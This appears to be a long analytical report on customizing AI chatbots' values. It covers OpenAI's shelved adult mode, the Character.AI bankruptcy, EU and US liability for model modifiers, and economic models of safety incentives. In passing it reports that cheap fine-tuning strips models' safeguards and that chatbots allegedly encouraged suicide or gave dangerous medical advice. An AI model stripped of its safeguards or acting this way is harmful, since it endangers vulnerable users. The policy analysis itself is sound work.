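OpenAI nearly followed xAI. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow sexually explicit conversations for adults, on the principle that it should "treat adult users like adults". According to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), OpenAI first planned to launch the feature in December, then in the first quarter of 2026. On 25 March the Financial Times reported that the company had postponed it indefinitely to do long-term research on explicit chats and emotional attachment.

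OpenAI's advisory board on well-being had unanimously opposed the plan, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. One adviser said the company risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI was already facing at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. Some employees doubted that the project fit the company's mission. In January OpenAI had fired a policy executive who spoke out against the project, though it gave a different reason.

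Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". As in the two-vendor game, the established vendor had more to lose than the newcomer. More than half of the organisations in the March survey used OpenAI and planned to keep doing so, and almost none used Grok. The pressure to match Grok had probably also eased by then, because Grok was starting to lose American users.

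OpenAI also had trouble building the feature. Its models had learned to avoid sexual content, and when engineers trained them on data that included it, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were hard to filter out. This is a more serious case of the side effects that Arora and colleagues found. OpenAI could easily afford the training runs, but it had difficulty allowing erotica without also allowing more extreme content.

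The last problem was telling adults from children. OpenAI planned to estimate users' ages from their behaviour instead of checking documents, but its system judged about 12 percent of minors to be adults. The Decoder puts the number of minors using ChatGPT at 100 million a week, so about 12 million could have opened the adult mode. The Next Web gives the error rate as roughly 10 percent of users.

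A stricter threshold would keep out more minors but also turn away more adults. A vendor can let those adults prove their age with a document, but people may be reluctant to hand over a passport to read erotica. Each adult who refuses further reduces the vendor's potential gain from offering it.

OpenAI has not revived the plan. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported in September that the mode had no launch date and that ChatGPT still limited erotic content.

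### A stricter setting from the same vendor

In August 2026 OpenAI launched a stricter value setting, ChatGPT for Teens. It uses no romantic language and doesn't imply that the chatbot has feelings, according to Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens*. OpenAI tries to enrol young people automatically, so they don't have to choose it, according to Bonifacic (2026), in *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*.

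The teen mode also depends on working out who is under 18, but mistakes matter less. If the system still took 12 percent of minors for adults, an adult mode would have let 12 million children get erotica on request, while the teen mode would leave them with the ordinary ChatGPT they had before. An age check can therefore be accurate enough for a strict setting but far too inaccurate for a permissive one. While age checks stay this unreliable, a large vendor that cares about its reputation will find it easier to add strict settings than loose ones.

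A company can add a strict setting that does not work. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, tested ChatGPT for Teens and called it "unsafe" and an "unacceptable risk". Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* that the product failed in five key areas.

In *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, Robbie Torney, who runs the group's AI programmes, told Harrison Dupré (2026) that parents would expect from the announcements a warning if their child is in trouble, a chatbot that doesn't pose as a friend, and help with learning that goes beyond doing the homework. Torney said the new version behaved much like the old one in all three respects, and parents wouldn't be able to tell.

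"Unacceptable" is a judgment about how much risk to tolerate, and a group that campaigns for children's safety may set a strict standard. The finding that little had changed is more serious because it concerns whether the product does what its name suggests. It also suggests a weakness in the market for restraint, because parents can see that a teen mode exists but can't easily see how it responds in the rare conversations that matter. A vendor can therefore gain much of the goodwill by announcing the mode, and has less to gain from the costly work of making it reliable unless an independent group tests it and publishes the results.

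### The bankruptcy of Character.AI

Character.AI is a chatbot service where people talk to invented characters or create their own. It was valued at $1 billion in 2023. It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as the company confirmed in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), citing "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds".

CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) reports that Megan Garcia sued the company in 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Other families also sued, alleging that the service gave children sexual content or encouraged suicide, self-harm or violence. The company settled five cases, including Garcia's, in early 2026. It had also barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters, which may have reduced its audience.

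Court filings attribute the bankruptcy of Character.AI, a permissive company, to high costs as well as legal trouble, which complicates its use as an argument for restraint. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a filing that cites high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that legal costs contributed to the collapse but that, by the company's own account, the business would have been unsustainable without them. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts the company's debts at more than $50 million and also cites high development costs.

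The lawsuits probably hastened the end of Character.AI, which was already losing too much money. It had the devoted users that xAI was trying to win with Ani, but it couldn't earn enough revenue from them. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) puts the winning bid for the service at over $32 million, and Disney is paying another $20 million, mainly to license some of Character.AI's technology and other intellectual property. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the buyer's $24.7 million cash payment covers 21 million accounts, or about $1.20 each.

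Venice is profitable, which shows that a company can make money with looser rules. A bankruptcy auction is a poor guide to what a healthy business is worth. Regulators in several states oppose the sale of Character.AI, and the court has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December 2026. The buyer won't receive the accounts of users under 18, so the service will start again with adults.

### What each side can claim

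People who expect a drift toward permissiveness can point to xAI. It was behind its rivals and loosened its settings to gain users, despite warnings from safety staff at X. Its downloads doubled, while strangers were harmed. OpenAI then planned to enter the same market. The pressure to stop came from the public and regulators in xAI's case, and from advisers, staff and investors in OpenAI's, rather than from customers.

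None of this shows that Grok's rivals had to offer sexual companions too. Gemini and Claude both gained share without them, and Grok's own recovery began with a better model. Kantrowitz predicted in February that stock-market investors would put pressure on companies that missed their growth targets to add such features. So far the evidence is mostly against this. OpenAI's investors argued for caution, and since SpaceX went public in June, Musk has promoted a tool for processing invoices.

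OpenAI's adult mode is the best evidence for the view that markets reward restraint. OpenAI gave up the feature after publicly promising it, partly because its investors thought the risk to its reputation outweighed the revenue. But that reasoning applies to a company with a large business to protect, not to xAI in 2025 or the small firms that already sell AI erotica. Consumers also didn't punish Grok when the scandal broke. Businesses mostly bought from other vendors, but probably because of those vendors' coding tools.

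The two vendors also differ in too many ways for a clean comparison. Grok comes bundled with a social network, has a famous and divisive owner, and for much of this period lagged behind its rivals at work tasks. Men make up 82 percent of its weekly users, but this is weak evidence that the companions attract men, because men also make up 78 percent of Claude's. A better test would be for one vendor to change only one setting for some of its users. xAI's restrictions in January came close to this, but they coincided with a burst of publicity.

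Grok Bot may also show whether business customers mind what else their vendor sells. SpaceX now sells an office agent and sexual companions under the same name. If businesses keep signing up, a vendor can apparently serve both markets, and one of the main commercial reasons for restraint is weaker than OpenAI's investors assumed.

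## Who is legally responsible after a model is customized

Suppose a woman with a cold asks a pharmacy's chatbot how much paracetamol she can take. It tells her twice the safe dose, and she damages her liver. This could have happened in four ways. She may have switched the chatbot to a mode meant for nurses. The pharmacy may have instructed the model to give doses without warnings. A modifier may have retrained the model for the pharmacy and made it less cautious. Or nobody changed anything, and the developer's default allowed the answer.

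This raises the legal questions of which firms owed duties to a regulator and which must compensate the woman. The answers can differ because a modifier whose changes are too small to count under the EU's AI rules may still have to pay for her injury, while a firm that breaks those rules may not have injured anyone.

### When a modifier becomes a model's provider

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose AI model is the company that develops it and puts it on the market under its own name. Providers must document the model, inform the firms that build on it, follow a copyright policy and summarize the training data. If the model poses "systemic risk", which mostly means it is among the most capable, the provider must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide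 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies another company's model takes on these duties. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The main sign of such a change is that the modification used more than a third as many computing operations as the original model's training. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model.

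Cheap value customization falls far below either number. Each training run by Nie and colleagues took about three hours on one A100 chip. Nvidia rates the A100 at up to 312 trillion operations per second for the kind of arithmetic common in training, so a run used at most

312 × 10¹² × 3 × 3,600 ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁸ operations.

The lower fallback is about 3.3 × 10²² operations, 10,000 times as many, and the higher one is a million times as many. One A100 running at full speed would take 3.4 years to reach the lower fallback and would cost about $59,000 to rent at $2 an hour. The average run by Arora and colleagues was much larger, at 38 hours on a faster H100, but the lower fallback is still about 240 times that size.

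The main test is no easier to meet. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations. To use a third as many, a modifier would have to train the whole model on another 5 trillion tokens, whereas Nie and colleagues used 594 statements.

The European Commission expects that few modifiers currently meet the compute threshold, which it describes as forward-looking. It reasons that a modifier who uses that much compute has probably changed the model considerably, in ways the original provider couldn't foresee. Even then, the basic duties cover only the modification and the data used for it. A modifier who crosses the threshold with a systemic-risk model also takes on the full set of systemic-risk duties.

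### Why a compute test misses changes of values

Compute is a fair measure of how much new material a model could have learned, but removing a refusal requires no new material. The model can already state what dose of paracetamol is dangerous or write a threatening letter, and training only has to change when it does so. Changes to instructions or filters involve no training, so the compute test doesn't measure them.

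Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, warn that any criterion based on compute will miss safeguard removal that takes little compute, and can also miss gains in ability. They cite research by Davidson and colleagues on techniques for improving finished models. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent of the original training, yet most of the techniques improved test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Williams and colleagues offer aviation regulation as an example to follow. A company that modifies a certified aircraft must show how the change affects the whole aircraft, however little work the change took.

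Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, describe how a new risk could go unassessed. Suppose an organization fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on hate speech. If the organization isn't a provider, it has no duty to assess the new risk. The original developer has no such duty either, since it didn't do the training and may not know about it.

The guidelines may leave room to close this gap. The underlying test is whether the change is significant, and the one-third figure is only "indicative", so the Commission could argue that a small training run had significantly changed a model's systemic risk. However, its *General FAQ* states that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", when they pass the one-third mark. A modifier below that mark who relied on the FAQ would have good reason to feel safe. Neither document binds the EU's Court of Justice, which has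 final authority to interpret the Act.

Hacker and Holweg would keep the compute threshold and add a structured risk assessment. A modifier who found a major new risk would become a provider even if the modification used little compute. An ordinary system prompt wouldn't count as a substantial modification, but one that told the model to produce hate speech or deceive people could. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring the change in behaviour by comparing the capabilities or individual answers of the original and modified models.

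Both proposals fit value customization much better than a compute test does, but they would make customization more expensive. A modifier who spent $6 on training would have to pay for an assessment just to learn whether the rules applied. A behavioural test could also count a harmless shift in tone as a large change and miss a dangerous answer that appears only in rare circumstances.

For some harms, the EU has avoided the problem by banning systems based on what they generate. According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, since 2 December 2026 nobody may sell, deploy or use an AI system that generates intimate images of people without their explicit consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban applies regardless of how much compute went into the system.

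### Settings in high-risk systems

The AI Act has a separate test for high-risk systems, which include products for recruitment, education and law enforcement. Before selling one, the provider must assess it to ensure that it meets the Act's requirements for its intended purpose. A later change is a "substantial modification" if the provider didn't foresee it in that assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the purpose. Whoever makes such a change becomes the provider and must have the system assessed again. The same applies to a firm that repurposes an ordinary AI system for a high-risk use.

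These rules could apply to a change that costs nothing, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment adopted in summer 2026, delayed them. According to the leasing federation Leaseurope, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into other products.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a Brussels research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft, gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool for ranking job applicants. The retailer's staff use the vendor's own menu to change how the tool weighs different qualities and to lower the cut-off for the shortlist. They alter no code or training data, but the tool may now treat some groups of applicants differently. CERRE considers it unsettled whether this is a substantial modification. It wants official guidance to cover such cases, along with new system prompts,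 replaced filters and changed safety thresholds.

Legal responsibility depends largely on what the vendor included in its first assessment, and CERRE points out that this gives vendors a strategic choice. If a vendor assesses all fifty of its settings, customers can switch between them without creating new legal duties. Assessing only the default avoids most of the testing, but a customer who picks another setting may then become the provider without realizing it.

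Experts also disagree about when an ordinary chatbot becomes high-risk. Hacker and Holweg think a company becomes a provider as soon as its personnel department uses ChatGPT for initial screening of a few candidates, even if people check the results. CERRE finds the line less clear when staff only ask for summaries or comparisons of CVs and do the ranking themselves. It warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers.

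### Compensation in the EU

The injured woman's best route to compensation is the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which explicitly covers software, including AI. She would have to show that a product was defective and that the defect injured her, but not that anyone was careless. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for member states to write the directive into national law. The new rules apply to products that reach the market after that date, and older products stay under the previous rules.

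The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to consumers' property and the loss of their data. It doesn't cover discrimination, defamation or purely financial loss, so it would do little for a tenant who left her flat early because of a landlord's AI-written letter.

More than one firm can count as the manufacturer. According to ActuIA, a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable for injuries even if it wasn't at fault. That would include the pharmacy if its name is on the chatbot. The developer may be liable for a defective component. Hacker and Holweg explain that anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others also becomes a manufacturer. The modifier isn't liable for defects in the parts it left alone.

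Responsibility here also depends on what counts as a "substantial" change. Hacker and Holweg want courts to use the AI Act's concept, so that every new provider is also a new manufacturer. If courts did this but also adopted the Commission's compute threshold, a modifier who cheaply removed a model's safeguards would escape both sets of rules. According to the Commission's FAQ, its guidelines apply only to the AI Act, which gives courts a reason not to adopt the threshold. EU law on general product safety instead counts a change as substantial if the original risk assessment didn't foresee it, it creates a new hazard or raises the risk, and the consumer didn't make it. Retraining that weakens a model's caution about drug doses would probably qualify under this definition.

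The directive also excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. This probably protects many of the hobbyists who publish permissive models, but a company that builds such a model into a product it sells can still be liable for the product. The directive's preamble states that information is not a product, and courts have yet to settle how this applies to a model's answers. A vendor might argue that a wrong dose is bad information, like an error in an e-book. The woman would argue that software designed to answer health questions is defective if it gives dangerous answers.

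Where the directive doesn't apply, victims depend on national law and usually have to prove that someone was careless. Hacker and Holweg cite a 2013 German case in which a company and its founder sued Google because its search suggestions paired the founder's name with "Scientology" and "fraud". The court held that Google had to act once it knew its automated suggestions were violating someone's rights. A deployer that ignores complaints about its chatbot could be liable for the same reason.

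The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal and the case for a new proposal. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Parliament is split on the idea. One Green member argued that "if a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative".

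### Compensation in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of the directive. Injured people rely on state law, usually claiming that a chatbot was defectively designed, that its maker failed to warn them, or that a firm was careless.

In an important early ruling in May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed most of Megan Garcia's claims against Character.AI to proceed. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about ideas or expressions within it. She also allowed a claim against Google as the alleged maker of a component, the underlying language model. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the parties settled in early 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

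Conway's distinction is hard to apply to value settings. A missing age check is clearly part of an app's design. A setting that permits graphic violence or frank medical advice is also a design choice, but the harm comes through the words the model writes. Plaintiffs will probably do better by challenging how a vendor built, tested or labelled a setting than by challenging a single answer.

States are suing OpenAI too. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight other states followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI says it has built industry-leading protections for younger users. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes another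 suit, filed by California on 16 November, that accuses OpenAI of developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and of misleading the public about safety.

The state suits mainly concern OpenAI's own products and conduct, so they may settle little about the liability of those who modify a model. States also usually seek penalties and product changes, so even a complete victory might not compensate the people injured.

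Two other cases that Blycha and colleagues cite involve companies that use someone else's AI. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The decision does not bind American courts, but an American pharmacy that made the same argument would probably lose too. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal court in California let a claim proceed that a company selling AI tools for screening job applicants had acted as the employers' agent. A vendor can therefore face a claim over decisions that its customers formally make.

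A developer has a stronger defence if someone else has modified its model. Under the traditional American rule, a seller is strictly liable only if the product reaches the user without substantial change, and a model has clearly changed if someone has removed its refusals. However, Hacker and Holweg cite a 1995 Ohio decision holding that failure to design against foreseeable misuse can be a defect. A developer of open-weight models can hardly say it didn't foresee modification when thousands of permissive versions are already online. It is harder to say what the developer should have done, because no known safeguard reliably survives retraining.

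### The overdose in each of the four cases

| What happened | Who might have to pay in the EU | Who might have to pay in the US | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The woman chose the nurse mode | The pharmacy and the developer, perhaps less because of her own fault | The same firms, with a similar reduction | Whether a mode that anyone can open is defective |
| The pharmacy wrote the instruction | The pharmacy; perhaps the developer | The pharmacy, if careless; perhaps the developer | Whether the developer should have blocked such instructions |
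| A modifier retrained the model | The modifier and the pharmacy | The modifier and the pharmacy; the developer if the change was foreseeable | What counts as a substantial change |
| The developer's default allowed it | The developer and the pharmacy | The developer; the pharmacy if it chose or tested the model carelessly | Whether a wrong answer is a product defect |

The pharmacy appears in every row because it offered the chatbot to customers. It can't easily avoid responsibility by leaving the settings unchanged.

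In the nurse-mode case, responsibility depends partly on how the menu offered the mode. If the vendor checked professional licences and the woman used a friend's login, much of the fault is hers. If users could turn the mode on with one tap and it was labelled "detailed answers", the vendor should have expected patients to use it.

Hacker and Holweg would divide responsibility between a developer and a modifier by comparing the two versions of the model. Say a court-appointed expert asks each version the woman's question 10,000 times. If the original never gives a dangerous dose and the retrained version gives one 200 times, the modifier caused the harm. If the original gives one 150 times and the retrained version 300 times, both contributed, and the woman may be able to claim the full amount from either.

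This test only works if someone has kept the original model, and vendors regularly retire old versions. It also favours developers whose models are safe when released but can be made unsafe for a few dollars. The original would pass even if its developer knew how easily others could remove the safeguards. Hacker and Holweg accept that a developer may also be liable for failing to guard against foreseeable alteration.

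### What contracts can shift

Developers use contracts to forbid some uses and to pass the cost of others on to deployers. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) compared the usage policies of 30 developers and found 127 distinct restrictions. Twenty-six of the policies banned disinformation, but only eight explicitly mentioned medical advice. Developers have since revised many of these policies, but with such variety, a deployer that uses several models could easily break one developer's rules while following another's.

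Developers make a usage policy binding through their terms of service or, for many open-weight models, through the licence. A developer that hosts its own model can limit or close the account of a customer who breaks the rules. If someone has downloaded the model, the developer has no account to close and would have to find the person and sue. Klyman reports that usage policies are difficult to enforce and that developers rarely reveal how they enforce them.

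An indemnity is a promise by one firm to cover another's losses. Suppose the pharmacy has promised to cover any claim arising from its instructions, and a court orders it and the developer jointly to pay the woman €500,000. She can collect the whole sum from the developer, which can then demand it from the pharmacy. If the pharmacy is bankrupt, the developer bears the loss. The indemnity doesn't limit what the woman can claim, because she never agreed to it.

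The woman may also have accepted terms of use when she opened the chatbot. Under the EU directive, those terms can't exclude or limit a manufacturer's liability to her. In the United States, they may matter more. For example, they may send her claim to private arbitration, though courts don't enforce every such clause. The terms can't bind a tenant who receives a threatening letter and has never used the chatbot.

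Companies have more freedom to decide by contract who bears financial losses. ActuIA reports that the bank JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. The directive doesn't cover lost money, so those customers would have to challenge that contract term under other laws.

### Proposals for regulating modifiers

Compensation comes only after someone has been hurt, and a hobbyist who publishes a model anonymously may be impossible to find or unable to pay. Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI consider three approaches that governments could combine to prevent harm from modified models.

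Governments could regulate modifiers directly by requiring them to register, document their changes, test the modified model or restore lost safeguards. A regulator could then act against a dangerous modification without waiting for the original developer. But there are thousands of modifiers, and the regulator would struggle to check them all. Many are small, and compliance costs could drive some out of the market and lead others to ignore the rules. Modifiers who can access a closed model only through the developer's service may also be unable to tell which safeguards their training has damaged.

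The law could instead make developers responsible for limiting what modifiers can do. Developers could vet customers, monitor training jobs, block certain data or leave a safety margin for likely changes. OpenAI already did something similar when it refused to train El and Zou's election model. This approach keeps the number of regulated firms small, but developers might ban useful modifications or monitor customers too closely. A developer could also set up a subsidiary to do training it is forbidden to do itself. The biggest weakness is that many of these controls are impractical for open-weight models, where permissive modification is most common.

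Instead of passing new regulation, governments could also clarify how injury law applies to modifiers or publish voluntary guidance. Injury law can deal with harms that nobody predicted, and it places no burden on modifiers who cause no harm. However, victims rarely have the technical evidence to show who was at fault, and courts develop new rules slowly. Modifiers with little money or time may ignore voluntary guidance, and those who remove safeguards on purpose almost certainly will.

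Williams and colleagues recommend starting with guidance and including modification risks in any rules for developers. If modified models still cause enough harm, they recommend that governments regulate a small group of modifiers, those who modify an already regulated model and either knowingly make significant changes to its safeguards or have another reason to think they have created an unacceptable risk. These modifiers would have to register and show that the risk is acceptable or that they have controlled it.

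This is a better test for value customization than compute, because it would cover a $6 training run meant to remove refusals. It would probably miss accidental changes. For example, Arora and colleagues trained models for creativity, and those models also refused fewer harmful requests. The test's coverage would also depend on which original models the rules applied to. Many permissive models are small enough to run on a laptop, so rules limited to the most capable models would leave them out.

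Enforcement would still be difficult because at least 1,055 people or groups have published permissive models, according to 10a Labs. Williams and colleagues leave open whether websites that host models should have duties of their own. A regulator would have far fewer organizations to supervise if it oversaw these sites, which could require uploaders to identify themselves or declare what they changed.

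## How the placing of responsibility changes safety effort

When a court makes a modifier pay for an injury, other modifiers learn what a similar injury would cost them, and some take more care. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that responsibility should therefore fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent an accident at the lowest cost. Pardolesi and Tassone, in *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, explain that the goal is to minimise the total cost of accidents, precautions, spreading losses, and running the legal system.

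This approach fails if the responsible party can't pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed what happens then. Let *x* be the cost of a party's precautions, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident with those precautions, *h* the harm and *y* everything the party owns. Society does best when the party minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*

But nobody can lose more than they own, so a liable party instead minimises

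*x* + *p*(*x*) × (*y* or *h*, whichever is smaller)

A party is "judgment-proof" if its assets are worth less than the harm it might cause. Such a party takes too little care, and if its assets are small enough, it takes none.

### Who prevents a harm of 100

Suppose a modifier retrains a developer's model, and the new version will do 100 units of harm to outsiders unless someone prevents it. Prevention would cost the developer 30 and the modifier 60. The modifier has assets worth 40.

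| Who is liable | What happens | Spent on prevention | Harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the modifier | It takes no care and loses its 40 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Only the modifier, if it owned 200 | It prevents the harm | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| The developer | It prevents the harm | 30 | 0 | 30 |

A modifier with only 40 would rather lose it all than spend 60 on safety, so the harm occurs and the victims are still 60 short after taking everything the modifier has. Making the developer liable costs society the least.

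Rare disasters make the problem worse. A one-in-ten chance of a harm of 1,000 also has an expected harm of 100, but the modifier faces only a one-in-ten chance of losing 40. Its expected loss is 4, so it would not spend even 5 to prevent the disaster.

A modifier can also escape liability because nobody can find it. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan call this the "disappearing defendant" problem in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*. If victims can identify only one modifier in four, a modifier with assets of 200 could pay for a harm of 100 in full but expects to pay only 25, so it won't spend 60 to prevent the harm.

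So far the modifier has been strictly liable, which means it pays for the harm however careful it was. Shavell finds that a negligence rule, under which only careless parties pay, works better on people with few assets. Suppose that care worth 30 units of the modifier's time would cut the chance of harm from certain to one half. Under strict liability, taking care costs the modifier 30 plus a half chance of losing 40, for an expected total of 50, so it prefers to do nothing and lose 40. Under a negligence rule, a careful modifier owes nothing, so it spends the 30 to avoid losing 40. However, the victims then bear the remaining risk, and a court has to decide what counts as careful in a kind of work that is only a few years old.

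### Many small modifiers

The high cost of retraining unintentionally limited who could modify models to organizations with assets to lose in a lawsuit. Now many people without such assets can modify them too.

The case for making the developer liable gets stronger as the number of modifiers grows, provided that one safeguard protects every version. If ten modifiers would each cause 100 units of harm, the developer can prevent all of it by spending 30, while the modifiers would have to spend 600 in total.

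But a modifier may be able to remove the safeguard for almost nothing. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites 2024 research in which as few as ten training examples, costing less than $0.20 through OpenAI's service, undermined a model's safeguards. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) points out that a developer selling training as a service hosts the finished model, so the burden of keeping it safe falls on the developer. Such a developer can at least add examples of safe answers to the customer's training data, test the finished model, and shut it down if it is unsafe.

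A developer of open-weight models can do none of this after release. Its only sure way to prevent harm from modified versions may be to keep the model closed. Suppose that releasing the model would be worth 500 to users and 50 to the developer, and that modified versions would cause 100 in harm. A developer liable for all of that harm would keep the model closed to avoid a net loss of 50, and society would lose 550 in benefits to prevent 100 in harm. Strict liability for developers can therefore be too harsh when most of the benefits go to other people.

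Better tools could change who can prevent harm at the lowest cost. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) proposes a safety patch that people can apply to a model after someone else has modified it, without further training. If such a patch reduced the modifier's cost from 60 to 35, a modifier with assets of 40 would have reason to use it. The patch was tested only on small models, with 1 and 1.7 billion parameters. It also wouldn't stop modifiers who remove safeguards on purpose, because they wouldn't apply it.

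### When only the modifier knows the use

A developer often doesn't know how a customer plans to use a modified model. Frank answers about lethal doses are useful on a poison-control line but dangerous in an app for lonely teenagers, and the training data for the two might look nearly the same.

Suppose a developer serves ten modifiers, one of which plans a use that will cause 100 in harm. The developer can't tell which one, so it would have to spend 30 on each to prevent the harm, or 300 in all. It would rather pay for the harm. That modifier knows about the danger and could prevent it for 60, which makes it the cheapest avoider, but it owns only 40, less than the precaution costs. So neither party takes care, whichever is liable.

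A developer could get around this by asking customers how they plan to use the model. If it cost 1 to question each customer and the answers were honest, the developer could find the dangerous use for 10 and prevent the harm for another 30. This is a reason to make a hosting developer liable for uses it knew about or could have discovered cheaply, and to make modifiers liable for lying. Vetted access to looser settings already works somewhat like this, but people can download an open-weight model without answering any questions.

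Courts can also make matters worse if nobody can predict whom they will blame. *Least-Cost Avoidance*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, studies accidents that either of two parties could prevent, when neither knows the other's costs. Each party's precautions protect both from liability, so each has a reason to leave the work to the other. Suppose the developer in the example with one modifier thinks it has a one-in-four chance of being held responsible. It expects to pay 25, so it won't spend 30 on prevention. The modifier expects to lose three quarters of its 40, or 30, so it won't spend 60. The harm occurs even though a clear rule would have prevented it for 30.

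*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that when one deployer checks its AI systems, other firms benefit from the resulting tools, precedents and safety knowledge without paying for them. A deployer checks less when it has to pay for less of the harm, and doesn't check at all when it pays for none.

### The fine-tuning game

So far the developer and the modifier have acted separately, but many modifiers are paying customers who negotiate with the developer. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Games*, model this relationship. A "generalist" (the developer) builds a general model, and a "specialist" (a modifier that sells the result) adapts it for one field, such as medicine or law. The game has three steps:

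1. The two bargain over revenue. The developer will get a share *δ* and the specialist the rest.
2. The developer brings the model to performance level *α*₀, at a cost of *c*₀*α*₀².
3. The specialist raises it to *α*₁, at a cost of *c*₁(*α*₁ − *α*₀)², and they share revenue equal to *α*₁.

Squaring makes each further improvement more expensive than the last. For a given split, the players choose

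*α*₀ = *δ*/(2*c*₀) and *α*₁ = *α*₀ + (1 − *δ*)/(2*c*₁)

The developer and the specialist therefore each invest more when they get a larger share of the revenue. The main result is that they usually share revenue even if one has much higher costs, because each profits from the other's work. Suppose the developer's cost parameter, *c*₀, is 1 and the specialist's, *c*₁, is 0.5, so the specialist can improve the model at lower cost. A developer that could dictate the terms would take two thirds of the revenue and earn 0.33. If it took all the revenue, the specialist would add nothing and the developer would earn only 0.25.

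When there are many specialists, some improve the model, some resell it unchanged and some stay out. Each specialist's choice depends mostly on whether the model is already profitable in their field and whether a little more work would earn back its cost.

### How a weak safety rule can backfire

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) replaces performance with safety, so revenue now rises with the safety of the finished product. It also adds a regulator. Before bargaining starts, the regulator can set a minimum safety level for the developer's model, the specialist's finished product, or both. In the paper's numerical example, both cost factors are 1 and each unit of safety adds 1 to revenue.

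Without any rule, the developer and the specialist split the revenue equally. The developer brings safety to 0.25, and the specialist raises it to 0.50. When the regulator requires finished products to reach 0.49, safety falls to 0.49, even though the product was already safer than the rule requires.

Before the rule, the specialist added 0.25 to the product's safety, however safe the developer had made it. If the developer had done less, the product would have been less safe by the same amount, and both would have lost revenue. Under the rule, the specialist must make up any shortfall below 0.49. If they still split revenue equally, the developer can stop investing in safety. It saves 0.0625 in costs and loses only 0.005 in revenue, because the finished product is 0.01 less safe.

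| Rule | Developer's safety level | Finished product | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Minimum of 0.49 for the specialist, equal split | 0 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| The same rule, new split | 0.245 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0 |
| Minimums of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The third row shows the outcome Laufer and colleagues calculate when the developer and the specialist choose the revenue split that maximizes their joint profit. The developer invests almost as much as before, but takes 88 percent of the revenue and leaves the specialist with no profit.

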